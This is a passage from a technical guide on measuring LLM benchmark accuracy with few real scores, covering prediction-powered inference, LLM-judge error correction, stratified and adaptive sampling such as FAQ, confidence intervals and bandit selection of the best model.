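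Linear rescaling fits a straight line, aP + b, to the real labels in the sample and averages the line's values over all the items. The slope a plays the same role as the weight λ, and in large samples the method is equivalent to PPI++. Linear rescaling removed the losses but improved only slightly on using real labels alone. With 100 labels, it reduced the mean squared error by 2.4% on PPE Human Preference and 9.8% on PPE Correctness, and the reductions were similar with 400 labels. By the gain formula, a 9.8% reduction corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31.

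A badly scaled score can still contain useful information. When ArmoRM scored answers to mathematics problems, 8% of the answers in its lowest score band were correct, compared with 92% in its highest. Yet as predictions of correctness, its raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.47, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time. Rescaling them with 100 labels reduced the error to 0.20.

The best weight can also be above 1. Suppose the target's true chance of success is 50% on half of the questions and 90% on the rest, but the predictor gives 65% and 75%. The predictions differ by 10 points while the true success rates differ by 40, so the best weight is 4. Predictors that lean towards past models can bunch their predictions together like this. The standard PPI++ software limits the weight to between 0 and 1. *Calibeating* found that removing this limit lowered the error in 29 of 30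 settings on three older data sets about forests, galaxies and incomes.

### Small samples

In practice an evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few real scores that are too few to measure accuracy well. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what this costs. For normally distributed scores and a very large set of predictions, the variance of PPI++ relative to the plain average is

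(n − (n − 2)ρ²) / (n − 1)

which is below 1 only if ρ is greater than 1/√(n − 2). If the evaluator instead estimates the weight on one half of the sample, applies it to the other, and then swaps the halves, the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Real scores | Lowest useful ρ, weight from the same scores | Lowest useful ρ, swapped halves | Gain at ρ = 0.5, weight from the same scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
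| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.33 |

These thresholds are not very demanding, and missing them does little harm. If the predictions are pure noise, estimating the weight from 20 scores raises the variance by about 5%, or 11% with swapped halves. Fixing the weight at 1 risks a much larger increase.

The thresholds can be too optimistic for benchmark scores, which are not normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also tested PPI++ on protein data where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real labels. Even with predictions that good, PPI++ needed about 10 real labels to beat the plain average, and about 20 with swapped halves. For right-or-wrong scores, they derived the exact variance from three quantities: how often the predictor gives a positive verdict, how often its positive verdicts are correct,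 and how often its negative verdicts are correct. In their illustration, PPI++ with 50 labels was the best method across the whole plausible range of predictors, but with 20 labels no single method was.

The reported interval is a bigger concern. When the weight comes from the same scores as the estimate, the usual formula subtracts a squared number from the plain average's estimated variance. The interval is therefore never wider than the plain one, even when the true error is larger. In the protein experiment with 20 labels, coverage fell to 87%, while using swapped halves kept it close to the plain average's coverage.

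Flexible methods need more real scores. *Calibeating* also reports a simulation in which a neural network, rather than a straight line, rescaled the predictions. With 20 real scores and badly distorted predictions, this method's typical error was 9.7 times that of the plain average. In the worst run, the rescaled predictions hardly varied, so dividing by their variance produced a weight of 1,238. With 50 or more real scores, the method's error was about 60% of the plain average's.

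In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared correction methods on four collections of text, with labels from four language models. They set a minimum of 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable below that. But they were estimating five regression coefficients at once, and estimating a single accuracy probably takes fewer labels.

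Averaged over the collections, PPI had a lower error than the expert labels alone at every sample size. A second method, design-based supervised learning, fits a model of the expert labels on held-out folds and corrects it using the known sampling probabilities. Its average error was lower than PPI's, but on one collection, about misinformation, design-based supervised learning was worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues looked for the cause and did not find it, which is a reason to test a correction on similar data before relying on it.

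### Judges' error rates

An LLM judge can be biased even if it accepts wrong answers (false positives) and rejects right ones (false negatives) at the same rate. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and both rates are 20%. The judge rejects 14 right answers and accepts 6 wrong ones, so it scores the model at 62%, which is 8 points too low. The errors don't cancel because there are more right answers to reject than wrong ones to accept.

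Here the Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.70. Its denominator, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

For a model with 70% accuracy, the table shows how wide each method's interval would be relative to the interval from the human grades alone. The figures follow from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and assume the judge has graded a very large number of answers.

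| Judge's error rate in each direction | J | PPI++ | PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 2.50 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 5.3 |

*Efficient Inference* proves that, in large samples, PPI never has a higher variance than Rogan–Gladen if the judge is better than chance, and that the two variances are equal only if the judge is perfect. For right-or-wrong verdicts, no standard method does better than PPI++ with its best weight.

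Real judges are often in the lower half of the table. In the test on chatbot votes described earlier, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. Leaving the verdicts uncorrected was worse, because for three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the resulting intervals never contained the true win rate.

If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, an evaluator can measure them once and then apply Rogan–Gladen to new models without any more human grading. Fiedler tested this shortcut on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma came out 12.7 points behind Qwen on the raw verdicts, and 33 points behind after Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates, with an interval from 19 to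 49 points.

If PPI++ shares human grades between models in this way, it becomes the same method. Fiedler shows that removing the bias then requires a weight of 1/J, which grows without limit as the judge gets worse. With separate human grades for each model, the best weight instead falls towards zero, so the estimate relies increasingly on the human grades.

With separate grades, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference. PPI++ is nearly unbiased over repeated samples, so the error may come from an unlucky split of the questions into graded and ungraded sets. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, all the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference. Shared Rogan–Gladen still put Gemma 9 points behind with Mistral Large as judge, even though the difference in J between the models was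 within sampling error.

### A limit for judges weaker than the model

A new frontier model may be better than any available judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) examines how many ground-truth labels a correction can save in that case.

They first showed how misleading the raw verdicts can be. They took the ten best models on HELM's version of MMLU in July 2024 and replaced the answer key with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate. The ranking changed drastically. Llama 3 70B was one of the ten, so it got a perfect score when graded against its own answers.

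For ranking models, the pattern of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose a judge answers 79% of two-option questions correctly. One model is right on all of those and on another 5% of the questions, and a second model is right on all of those and on another 10%. Their true accuracies are 84% and 89%. But when they are scored against the judge's answers, a correct answer counts as an error wherever the judge is wrong, so they score 95% and 90%, and the better model ranks second. By contrast, a judge with only 60% accuracy but random errors preserved the MMLU ranking almost perfectly.

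Human grades can correct these scores, but Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving is limited. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can do better than doubling the number of human grades. In other words, it can't save more than half of them. The result assumes that:

- the human grades come from a uniformly random sample
- the judge agrees with the human grades at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right
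- the correction uses only the grades and verdicts, not the content of the questions

For right-or-wrong verdicts, three numbers describe everything such a correction can use: the model's accuracy and the judge's two error rates. Dorner and colleagues applied the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, and found that PPI++ at its best weight reaches it. So the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), and it remains to show that ρ² is at most one half. Their argument for judges that give probabilities is the simplest:

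1. Replace each verdict with R, the true chance that an answer with that verdict is right. This can't reduce the squared correlation with the real scores.
2. For a given R, the mean squared error is R(1 − R). The expected disagreement with the real score is 2R(1 − R), so the squared error is half the disagreement.
3. If the judge is no better than the model, the disagreement is at least 1 − μ, so the squared error is at least (1 − μ)/2.
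4. The real scores have a variance of μ(1 − μ). The judge therefore leaves at least a share 1/(2μ) of that variance unexplained.

That share is 1 − ρ², so the gain is at most 2μ. The limit is 1.4 for a model with 70% accuracy and approaches 2 only as accuracy approaches 100%. For a model with 90% accuracy, the limit is 1.8, and the judge that reaches it rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones.

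By the same argument, the limit is higher for better judges. A judge with half the model's error rate can multiply the effective sample size by at most 4.

One assumption behind the limit can fail on questions with more than two options, where a judge and a model can give different wrong answers. The judge then correctly marks the model wrong even though its own answer is also wrong, so its agreement with the real scores can be higher than its own accuracy. In principle, a judge weaker than the model could then exceed the limit.

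In the experiments, gains rarely exceeded 2. On MMLU, right-or-wrong verdicts produced gains above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of its single choice increased the gains. The gains were still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge.

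Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

### Predictors trained on other models' records

The factor-of-two limit depends on how often P agrees with the target's real scores, not on how capable the source of P is. Agreement and capability are closely linked for a judge that has to solve the question itself. But a predictor trained on other models' records only has to predict which questions the target will get right, without solving them. Records from weaker models can show this if the same questions are hard for all the models.

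Suppose a target succeeds on 98% of the easier questions, which make up 65% of the benchmark, and on 18% of the rest. Its accuracy is 70%. Given these rates, a predictor can predict success on the easier questions and failure on the others, and it will be right 92% of the time. The limit doesn't apply because 92% is well above 70%. The correlation is 0.83, and the gain is about 3.3.

To exceed a gain of 2, and so save more than half the questions, such a predictor must agree with the real scores more often than the target answers correctly. A predictor that predicted success on every question would be right exactly as often as the target, but its predictions would have zero correlation with the real scores.

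Few predictors are nearly as good as the one in the example, especially for new frontier models. Zhang and colleagues found only small gains for stronger targets. Larger gains were mathematically possible, but the predictions were not good enough to achieve them.

### Stratification

An evaluator can also use predictions to decide which questions to sample. Stratified sampling divides the benchmark into groups, such as subjects or bands of predicted score, and draws questions at random from each. The estimate is the average of the group results, weighted by group size. Sampling this way reduces the chance of drawing too many easy questions.

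For example, an evaluator sorts a benchmark into three groups by predicted score:

| Predicted score | Share of benchmark | Target's true accuracy | Variance within the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.23 |

Overall accuracy is 70%, so scores across the whole benchmark have a variance of 0.21. If the evaluator samples each group in proportion to its size, the estimate's precision depends only on the variance within groups, which has a weighted average of 0.16. The estimate is then as precise as one from a simple random sample about 1.3 times as large. Correcting with predictions that have a correlation of about 0.48 with the true scores would give the same gain. Sampling the middle and low groups more heavily could raise the factor to nearly 1.4.

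Unlike PPI++, this method has no weight to estimate. If the predictions are useless, the groups all have similar accuracy, and proportional sampling does about as well as plain sampling. The evaluator must choose the groups before seeing the target's scores and sample at least two questions from each to estimate the variance.

Stratified PPI applies the correction within each group and can use a different weight in each, which helps if a judge is reliable in some subjects and poor in others. It might also get around the factor-of-two limit, because a judge that is weaker overall than the model it evaluates may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked this on the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gain from its verdicts stayed below 2 in every subject. Even when Claude judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded 2 in only 6 subjects.

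### Comparing the gain with the cost of more questions

Predictions are worth paying for if they cost less than the extra questions that would give the same precision:

cost of predictions < (n′ − n) × cost of one real score

where n′ comes from the formula near the start of this section.

An agent evaluation on SWE-bench Verified might cost about $1.65 per task. With 100 of the 500 tasks run and a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual scores, the corrected estimate is as precise as a plain sample of 125 tasks. The predictions therefore save 25 tasks, or about $40. That is worthwhile if a fitted predictor already exists, but it would not cover an engineer's time to build one. For multiple-choice questions that cost a cent each, running more of them is nearly always simpler.

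With human grading, however, corrected predictions can save money. Suppose an expert charges $15 per grade and has graded 200 of a model's 10,000 answers, while a judge can grade all 10,000 for $100. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with the expert's grades, they improve the estimate as much as 65 more expert grades, which would cost about $970. A correlation of 0.3 would save about $290 in expert grading. The judge costs more than it saves only when the correlation is below about 0.18.

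The hard part is guessing the correlation in advance. A sample of 50 real scores is too small to measure it precisely, because an estimated correlation of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.13. The rehearsal on past models described earlier gives a better estimate if the mock targets are as far ahead of their source models as the real target is likely to be. For a frontier model, it would be sensible to plan for a gain of 1.1 or less, and to stratify the sample in any case, since stratifying takes almost no extra effort.

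The evaluator should also choose the method before seeing the target's scores. Reporting whichever of the plain and corrected estimates has the narrower interval would favour intervals that are too narrow by chance, which would reduce coverage.

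## Computing a confidence interval that can be trusted

If the evaluator draws the questions at random and fixes the predictor in advance, a valid interval takes little work. Compute S − λP for each sampled question, find the standard deviation s of those values, and report

corrected estimate ± 1.96 × s × √((1 − f) / n)

In the earlier example with 500 of 10,000 questions and λ = 0.80, s is about 0.33, so the interval is 70.4% ± 2.8 points, or 67.6% to 73.2%.

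The naive pooled interval doesn't account for the predictor's errors, while s measures them on the target model. Poor predictions therefore widen the interval based on s but don't reduce its coverage. Martinon and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a true rate of 55% and predictions that averaged 50%. They used 500 real scores and 1,000 further predictions, computed 90% intervals by resampling the data, and varied the correlation between predicted and real scores from 0.1 to 0.9. As the correlation rose, coverage stayed close to 90% and the average width fell from 7.2 points to 4.9.

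The factor 1.96 assumes that the estimate follows a normal curve over repeated samples. That assumption is reasonable with several hundred questions, but it can fail with 50 if the model is very strong. A model with 98% accuracy gets all 50 right about 36% of the time. When it does, the spread s is zero, and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Wilson's interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 93% to 100%.

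### Intervals that depend on the predictor being right

Item response models come with their own standard errors. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes how adaptive tests use them. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability θ and picks the question that is most informative at that ability. It stops once the standard error of θ is small enough:

standard error of θ = 1 / √(sum of the information from each question)

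In the Rasch model, a question that a model has probability P of answering correctly gives P(1 − P) of information about the model's ability. With 400 questions and P near 50%, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 / √(400 × 0.25) = 0.1. If benchmark accuracy rises by 0.19 per unit of ability, the standard error in accuracy is 1.9 points, and the 95% interval is ±3.7 points.

This calculation uses only predicted probabilities and never compares them with the real scores. Suppose the question difficulties are out of date and the predicted accuracy is 2.3 points too low, as in the LiveCodeBench example. The interval from 400 questions would then contain the true accuracy about 77% of the time. With 1,600 questions the interval would be half as wide, so coverage would drop to about 32%.

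Low-rank models have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues note that the uncertainty guarantees in earlier work on such models hold only if the model is correctly specified. Evaluators can still use a low-rank model for the predictions, as long as they compute the interval from the real errors S − P.

### When earlier scores choose the next question

Adaptive evaluation uses the scores so far to choose the next question, and often refits the predictor as new scores come in. This can reduce the number of questions needed, but a simple average of the scores may then be biased, even within a group of similar questions.

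Suppose a model is right on half of a large group of questions. The evaluator runs one of them at random. If the model gets it right, the evaluator moves on, and if the model fails, the evaluator runs three more to investigate. Half the time, the estimate for the group is 100%. The other half of the time, it averages (0 + 1.5) / 4, or 37.5%. The estimate therefore averages 68.75% over many repeats, although the true accuracy is 50%. It is too high because the evaluator runs extra questions only after a failure, when they can raise the group's score but not lower it.

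Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured this effect on 19 question-answering systems. Each system had 1,000 answers, and people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each one. The researchers divided the answers into ten bands by automatic score and revealed 250 of the judgments. The first 50 were a pilot that determined how many of the other 200 came from each band. Averaging the pilot and later judgments together within each band biased the estimate by up to 1.8 points, and the ordinary 95% intervals covered the true rate only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

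Liu and colleagues also combined the judgments in a way that is unbiased despite the adaptive quotas, but coverage was still only 85% to 93%. The estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance. As a result, a few samples gave very wide intervals and many gave intervals that were too narrow. When they substituted the true variance, which an evaluator would not know, coverage rose to between 94% and 95%.

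Small groups can cause the same problem without any adaptation, because a variance estimated from only two scores in a band is unreliable. In one test with 100 judgments and fixed quotas, coverage for one system was 85.5%.

### Weighting by selection probability

The remedy for the bias is to record the probability of each draw and divide by it. Let q be a question's probability of being drawn at the current step. The estimate from that step is

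(average of P over all N questions) + (S − P) / (N × q)

where S, P and q in the last term belong to the question drawn. This is the correction for unequal probabilities from earlier, applied to one draw at a time, and it is unbiased for the same reason.

The evaluator can update the predictions and selection probabilities after every answer, as in the earlier scheme that predicts each score from the ones before it. But the evaluator must fix both before each draw and give every question some chance of being selected.

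The final estimate is the average over all the steps. The size of one step's error can depend on earlier answers, but the error averages to zero whatever those answers were. A running total of such errors is called a martingale. The ordinary central limit theorem does not apply here because it assumes independent draws, but a version for martingales can justify a normal confidence interval.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tested the weighting on estimates of how often people prefer each of ten models. Unweighted methods had worse coverage as the sampling became more adaptive, and only the methods that weighted by selection probability remained valid. Adding an LLM judge's verdicts to the weighted estimate narrowed its intervals.

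### Factorized Active Querying

Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), the method that Wu and colleagues developed, combines this weighting with a low-rank predictor. It works as follows:

1. Fit the low-rank model to past results and freeze the question lists v. Start the target's list u at the average of the source models' lists, with their spread as the initial uncertainty.
2. Compute P for every question from the current u.
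3. Give every question a selection probability q.
4. Draw one question and run the target model on it.
5. Compute the step's estimate from the P and q that applied before the draw.
6. Update u and its uncertainty with the new score, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The selection probabilities combine two scores. One is √(P(1 − P)), which is higher for questions with more uncertain outcomes. If the predictions were the true chances of success, selection probabilities q proportional to this score would minimise the variance of one step, which would be the sum of P(1 − P)/q over all questions, divided by N². With these probabilities, a question with P = 50% is drawn about 2.3 times as often as one with P = 95%.

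The other score estimates how much a question's answer would reduce the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy by improving the estimate of u. It is high for questions that depend on a poorly measured ability that also matters for many other questions. FAQ can give this score more weight early, when u is still uncertain, and then phase it out. FAQ also keeps the first draws close to uniform so that it doesn't rely too heavily on a poor starting guess. It spreads a fixed share of the probability, 5% by default, evenly over all N questions, so no question's probability can fall below 0.05/N.

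For the interval, write c for a step's correction, (S − P)/(N × q), and M for the average prediction at that step. Let A be the average of S/(N × q) over all n steps, which is a rough estimate of accuracy that uses no predictions. Then

V = (average of c²) − (average of (A − M)²)

95% interval = final estimate ± 1.96 × √(V / n)

A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and c averages to μ − M rather than zero, so the subtraction is needed. The formula has no factor 1 − f because FAQ can draw the same question more than once.

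### Two steps on a five-question benchmark

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the low-rank model is a Rasch model, so only the target's ability θ is unknown. The estimate of θ starts at 1, with a variance of 1. The selection rule uses only √(P(1 − P)) and the 5% even share. The target would get three of the five questions right, so its true accuracy is 60%.

| Question | Difficulty | S | P | q | Estimate if drawn |
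| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −2 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.115 | 0.749 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.170 | 0.807 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.229 | 0.028 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.257 | 1.056 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.229 | 0.432 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the five possible estimates average 0.600, as they should. Suppose the first draw is D. The average prediction is 0.667, so the estimate is

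0.667 + (1 − 0.5) / (5 × 0.257) = 1.056

The update depends on w = P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for D. The variance of θ falls to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and θ rises to 1 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.4. All five predictions go up, and their average is now 0.728.

At the second step, C has P = 0.802 and q = 0.218. If it is drawn, the model fails and the estimate is

0.728 + (0 − 0.802) / (5 × 0.218) = −0.008

Neither estimate is a possible accuracy, but they average 0.524, which is not far from 0.6. The corrections are 0.389 and −0.736, so the average of c² is 0.347. A is also 0.389, the average of (A − M)² is 0.096, and V is 0.251. The interval is ±69 points, so two questions give almost no information about accuracy.

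### The FAQ experiment

Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on results for about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard. They used two collections of questions, MMLU-Pro with 12,032 questions and a combination of five benchmarks with 9,574. They sorted the models by release date, trained the predictor on the older half and evaluated the newer half. Each evaluation could use between 2.5% and 25% of the questions, and they repeated it 100 times per model with different random draws.

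With complete records for the older models, FAQ's effective sample size was 4 to 5 times that of uniform sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best baseline. The researchers chose that baseline after seeing the test results, which gave it an advantage. The intervals had close to 95% coverage, falling short by less than 1 percentage point at the smallest budgets. At a budget of 7.5%, coverage was also stable across the models' release dates and accuracy levels.

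But the gain over uniform sampling may be overstated. Wu and colleagues treat uniform sampling as a case of their baseline formula where each question has an independent chance n/N of being run and every prediction is zero. Taken literally, the formula divides the number of right answers by the planned number of questions, even if the sample turns out larger or smaller. Its variance is (1 − f)μ/n, compared with (1 − f)μ(1 − μ)/n for the plain average of exactly n questions. For a model with 40% accuracy, the first variance is 1.67 times the second. If the experiment used that formula, a reported gain of 5 would be a gain of 3 over the plain average. The comparison with the best baseline is much less affected.

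FAQ kept most of its advantage when the researchers damaged the historical data. The table gives its effective sample size relative to uniform sampling on the five benchmarks combined.

| Change to the historical data | 2.5% of questions | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest half of the source models removed | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ models removed, then tested on that family | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
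| 5% of all scores flipped at random | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 84% of the Qwen2.5 and QwQ scores flipped, then tested on that family | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Coverage stayed within 0.6 points of 95% in all of these tests, as the theory predicts. Flipping 5% of the scores at random did not widen the intervals, and FAQ did slightly better than it had with the undamaged data, possibly because the flips made its predictions less extreme.

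The gain was small when the benchmark had no history. Wu and colleagues tested this case on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by estimating each question's list v from MMLU-Pro questions with similar wording. The effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling. This may not be a real gain, because at small budgets a model with 25% accuracy, which is what guessing among four options would give, would score about 1.3 against the baseline formula above even without useful predictions.

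### Better predictions or better choice of questions

FAQ changes both the predictions and the choice of questions. Several of the tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that the predictions matter more.

They divided the newer models into four groups by how well the low-rank model predicted their scores before it had any of their answers. In the worst-predicted group, the predictions were right 66% of the time, and FAQ's effective sample size was 2.6 times that of uniform sampling. In the best-predicted group, the predictions were right 80% of the time, and the effective sample size was 5.4 times that of uniform sampling. The baselines, which used column averages as predictions or no predictions, never exceeded 2.3 times in the tests with damaged data.

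To isolate the effect of how questions are chosen, the researchers kept FAQ's low-rank predictor but replaced its sampling method with the one from Zrnic and Candès. That method goes through the benchmark in a fixed order and runs or skips each question at random, so it can't return to a skipped question. FAQ's intervals were clearly narrower when the budget was under about 10% of the benchmark. At larger budgets, the older method's intervals were narrower by similar margins.

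Two features of FAQ probably explain the reversal. First, once it has learned the target's abilities, unequal probabilities help little but still produce some large corrections. The best version of the older method at large budgets spread 75% of the probability evenly. Second, FAQ wastes some of its budget on repeated questions. For ordinary uniform sampling at a budget of 25%, allowing repeats raises the variance by a third.

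The five-question example also shows that unequal selection probabilities can help only a little. If the predicted chances are correct, using them while selecting questions with equal probability reduces the variance of a single draw from 0.222 to 0.159. Selecting questions by FAQ's rule reduces it only a little further, to 0.148. Unequal probabilities help more on a benchmark where many outcomes are nearly certain and the rest are close to even.

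Wu and colleagues did not compare FAQ with stratified sampling, a stronger alternative than uniform sampling. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this omission matters. They tested RobustASI, which uses a paid pilot to adjust its selection probabilities. It had a lower mean squared error than its uniform version for 18 of the 19 systems, but a lower error than a simple stratified average with equal sampling rates in each band for only four.

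FAQ makes the most sense for a team that repeatedly tests similar models on a large benchmark and has plenty of past results. Tuning FAQ's settings requires extra runs on other models, and such a team can spread that work over many evaluations. For a single evaluation, a stratified random sample is easier to check and may be nearly as precise.

### Large-sample and finite-sample guarantees

FAQ's estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, but its interval's coverage is guaranteed only as the number of questions grows without limit. The proof also requires that the average variance of the steps converges and that no single step dominates the total. The 5% even share helps with both because it limits the largest possible correction. The evidence that coverage is close to 95% with 300 questions comes from the experiments, not from a theorem.

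A finite-sample guarantee holds at a stated n, but it can be very expensive. Wu and colleagues give the example of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which uses only the largest possible size of each step's error. A question with the minimum probability of 0.05/N can produce a correction of up to 1/0.05 = 20. With 1,200 questions, the half-width of the 95% interval is then

20 × √(2 × ln(40) / 1,200) = 1.57

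or 157 points on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. The bound is so wide because it allows for the worst possible correction at every step, while the corrections that occur in practice are nearly all far smaller.

For the plain average of 1,200 random questions, the same kind of bound gives ±3.9 points, while the normal interval is about ±2.6 points for a model with 70% accuracy. An evaluator who needs a strict guarantee can therefore get a usable one from plain sampling, and might do better with it than with an adaptive method. Wu and colleagues note that sharper bounds for FAQ may be possible.

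### Stopping once the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator may want to check the interval as results come in and stop once it is narrow enough or excludes a pass mark. An ordinary 95% interval does not allow for this, because its 95% coverage holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%.

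A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability, so the evaluator can stop at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs such sequences for benchmark accuracy using FAQ's predictor. One version uses imaginary bets. For each possible accuracy m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against m on the result of every question. If m is the true accuracy, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains the values of m for which the gambler has not reached $20.

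Small selection probabilities slow this down because they can produce large corrections, so the gambler must bet less to avoid going into debt. For a gambler betting that accuracy is above 70%, the largest allowed stake is 1 / (0.7 + 1/(N × smallest q)). This is 0.59 with uniform sampling but only 0.048 if some questions have FAQ's minimum selection probability. With a stake that small, it takes many more questions to rule out a wrong value.

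Hsu and Shekhar compared selection rules on simulated benchmarks of 500 questions. No rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was often competitive with the adaptive rules. In the betting version, uniform sampling did much better than a targeted rule, even when the evaluator knew every question's true chance of success. Hsu and Shekhar cite *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), which argues that uniform sampling can also be competitive when questions arrive in a fixed order.

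### Sampling without replacement

Setting the probabilities of used questions to zero and rescaling the rest avoids running a question twice, but it is invalid if the estimate still divides by the original probabilities. In the five-question example, D has a probability of 0.266 at the second step. Removing it raises C's actual probability from 0.218 to 0.297, but the formula would still divide by 0.218. Averaged over all possible second draws, that step's estimate would be 44% instead of 60%.

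Wu and colleagues tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro. Coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets, and the estimates were hardly more accurate. The loss of coverage was slight at small budgets because few questions would have been repeated anyway. They recommend that FAQ continue to sample with replacement.

A valid way to avoid repeats is to adapt the earlier scheme that runs the questions in random order and predicts only those remaining. At each step, the evaluator divides the new error by the probability that the question had of being drawn at that step. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) showed how to combine these steps into an unbiased estimate called LURE, which equals the plain sample average if every remaining question is always equally likely to be drawn. For a version that includes predictions, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) proved a central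 limit theorem and gave an interval that the evaluator can compute from the sampled scores alone. This guarantee also applies only to large samples, and each remaining question must keep a minimum chance of selection.

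## Finding the best of many models on a limited budget

A team choosing among prompts, training checkpoints or rival models often only needs to know which one is best. An error in an accuracy estimate matters only if it changes which candidate comes first. Some heavily biased predictions are therefore harmless, but a bias of a few points on one strong model can change which model the team picks.

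### Shared and unequal bias

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on the same share f of a benchmark and pools real and predicted scores for each. Each estimate is off by 1 − f times that model's own prediction bias, so

estimated gap = true gap + (1 − f) × (bias for A − bias for B)

If the predictor is 5 points too low for both models, the biases cancel and the order is correct from the start. The pull towards past models also preserves the order if it is equally strong for both. For example, if the source models average 60% and the predictor keeps 70% of each model's distance from that average, models with accuracies of 72% and 70% get predicted scores of 68.4% and 67.0%.

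Now suppose A's true accuracy is 0.72 and B's is 0.70, and the predictor is 4 points too low for A but correct for B. This could happen if A's developer used a new training method that helps on questions older models failed. B's pooled estimate is 0.70 whatever the sample size. A's is 0.682 with 5% of the questions run, 0.69 with 25% and 0.70 with 50%. Pooling therefore picks the wrong model until the evaluator has run A on half the benchmark. In general, the share of questions needed is 1 − (true gap / difference in bias).

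| True gap | Bias differs by 2 points | By 4 points | By 6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 2 points | none | 50% | 67% |
| 3 points | none | 25% | 50% |

Plain sampling does much better in this example. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, scoring each model on its own random sample of 500 would put A first about 76% of the time, and samples of 2,200 would raise that to 95%.

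Running both models on the same questions helps further, because a sample that is too hard lowers both scores. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, meaning they agree on about 79% of questions, 1,200 shared questions are enough for 95%. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (2026) uses this effect in a selection method that gives all the remaining models the same questions and drops the weakest as it goes. The method had the lowest average error rate across 15 benchmarks and can cut the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three. It doesn't predict any scores, so it has no prediction bias to correct.

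An LLM judge's bias can also differ from one candidate to another. Ao and colleagues point out that collecting more of the judge's scores can then increase confidence in the wrong choice, and they prove that no number of these scores can guarantee finding the best candidate.

### UCB-E

Testing every candidate equally wastes most of the budget on models that are clearly not the best. Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, instead use the results so far to decide which candidate to test next. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, adapted one called UCB-E to benchmarks. It repeats three steps:

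1. For each candidate, compute its average real score so far plus a bonus of √(a/n), where n is the number of questions it has answered and a is a setting, usually 1.
2. Pick the candidate with the highest total and run it on a random question that it has not yet answered.
3. Update that candidate's average and bonus.

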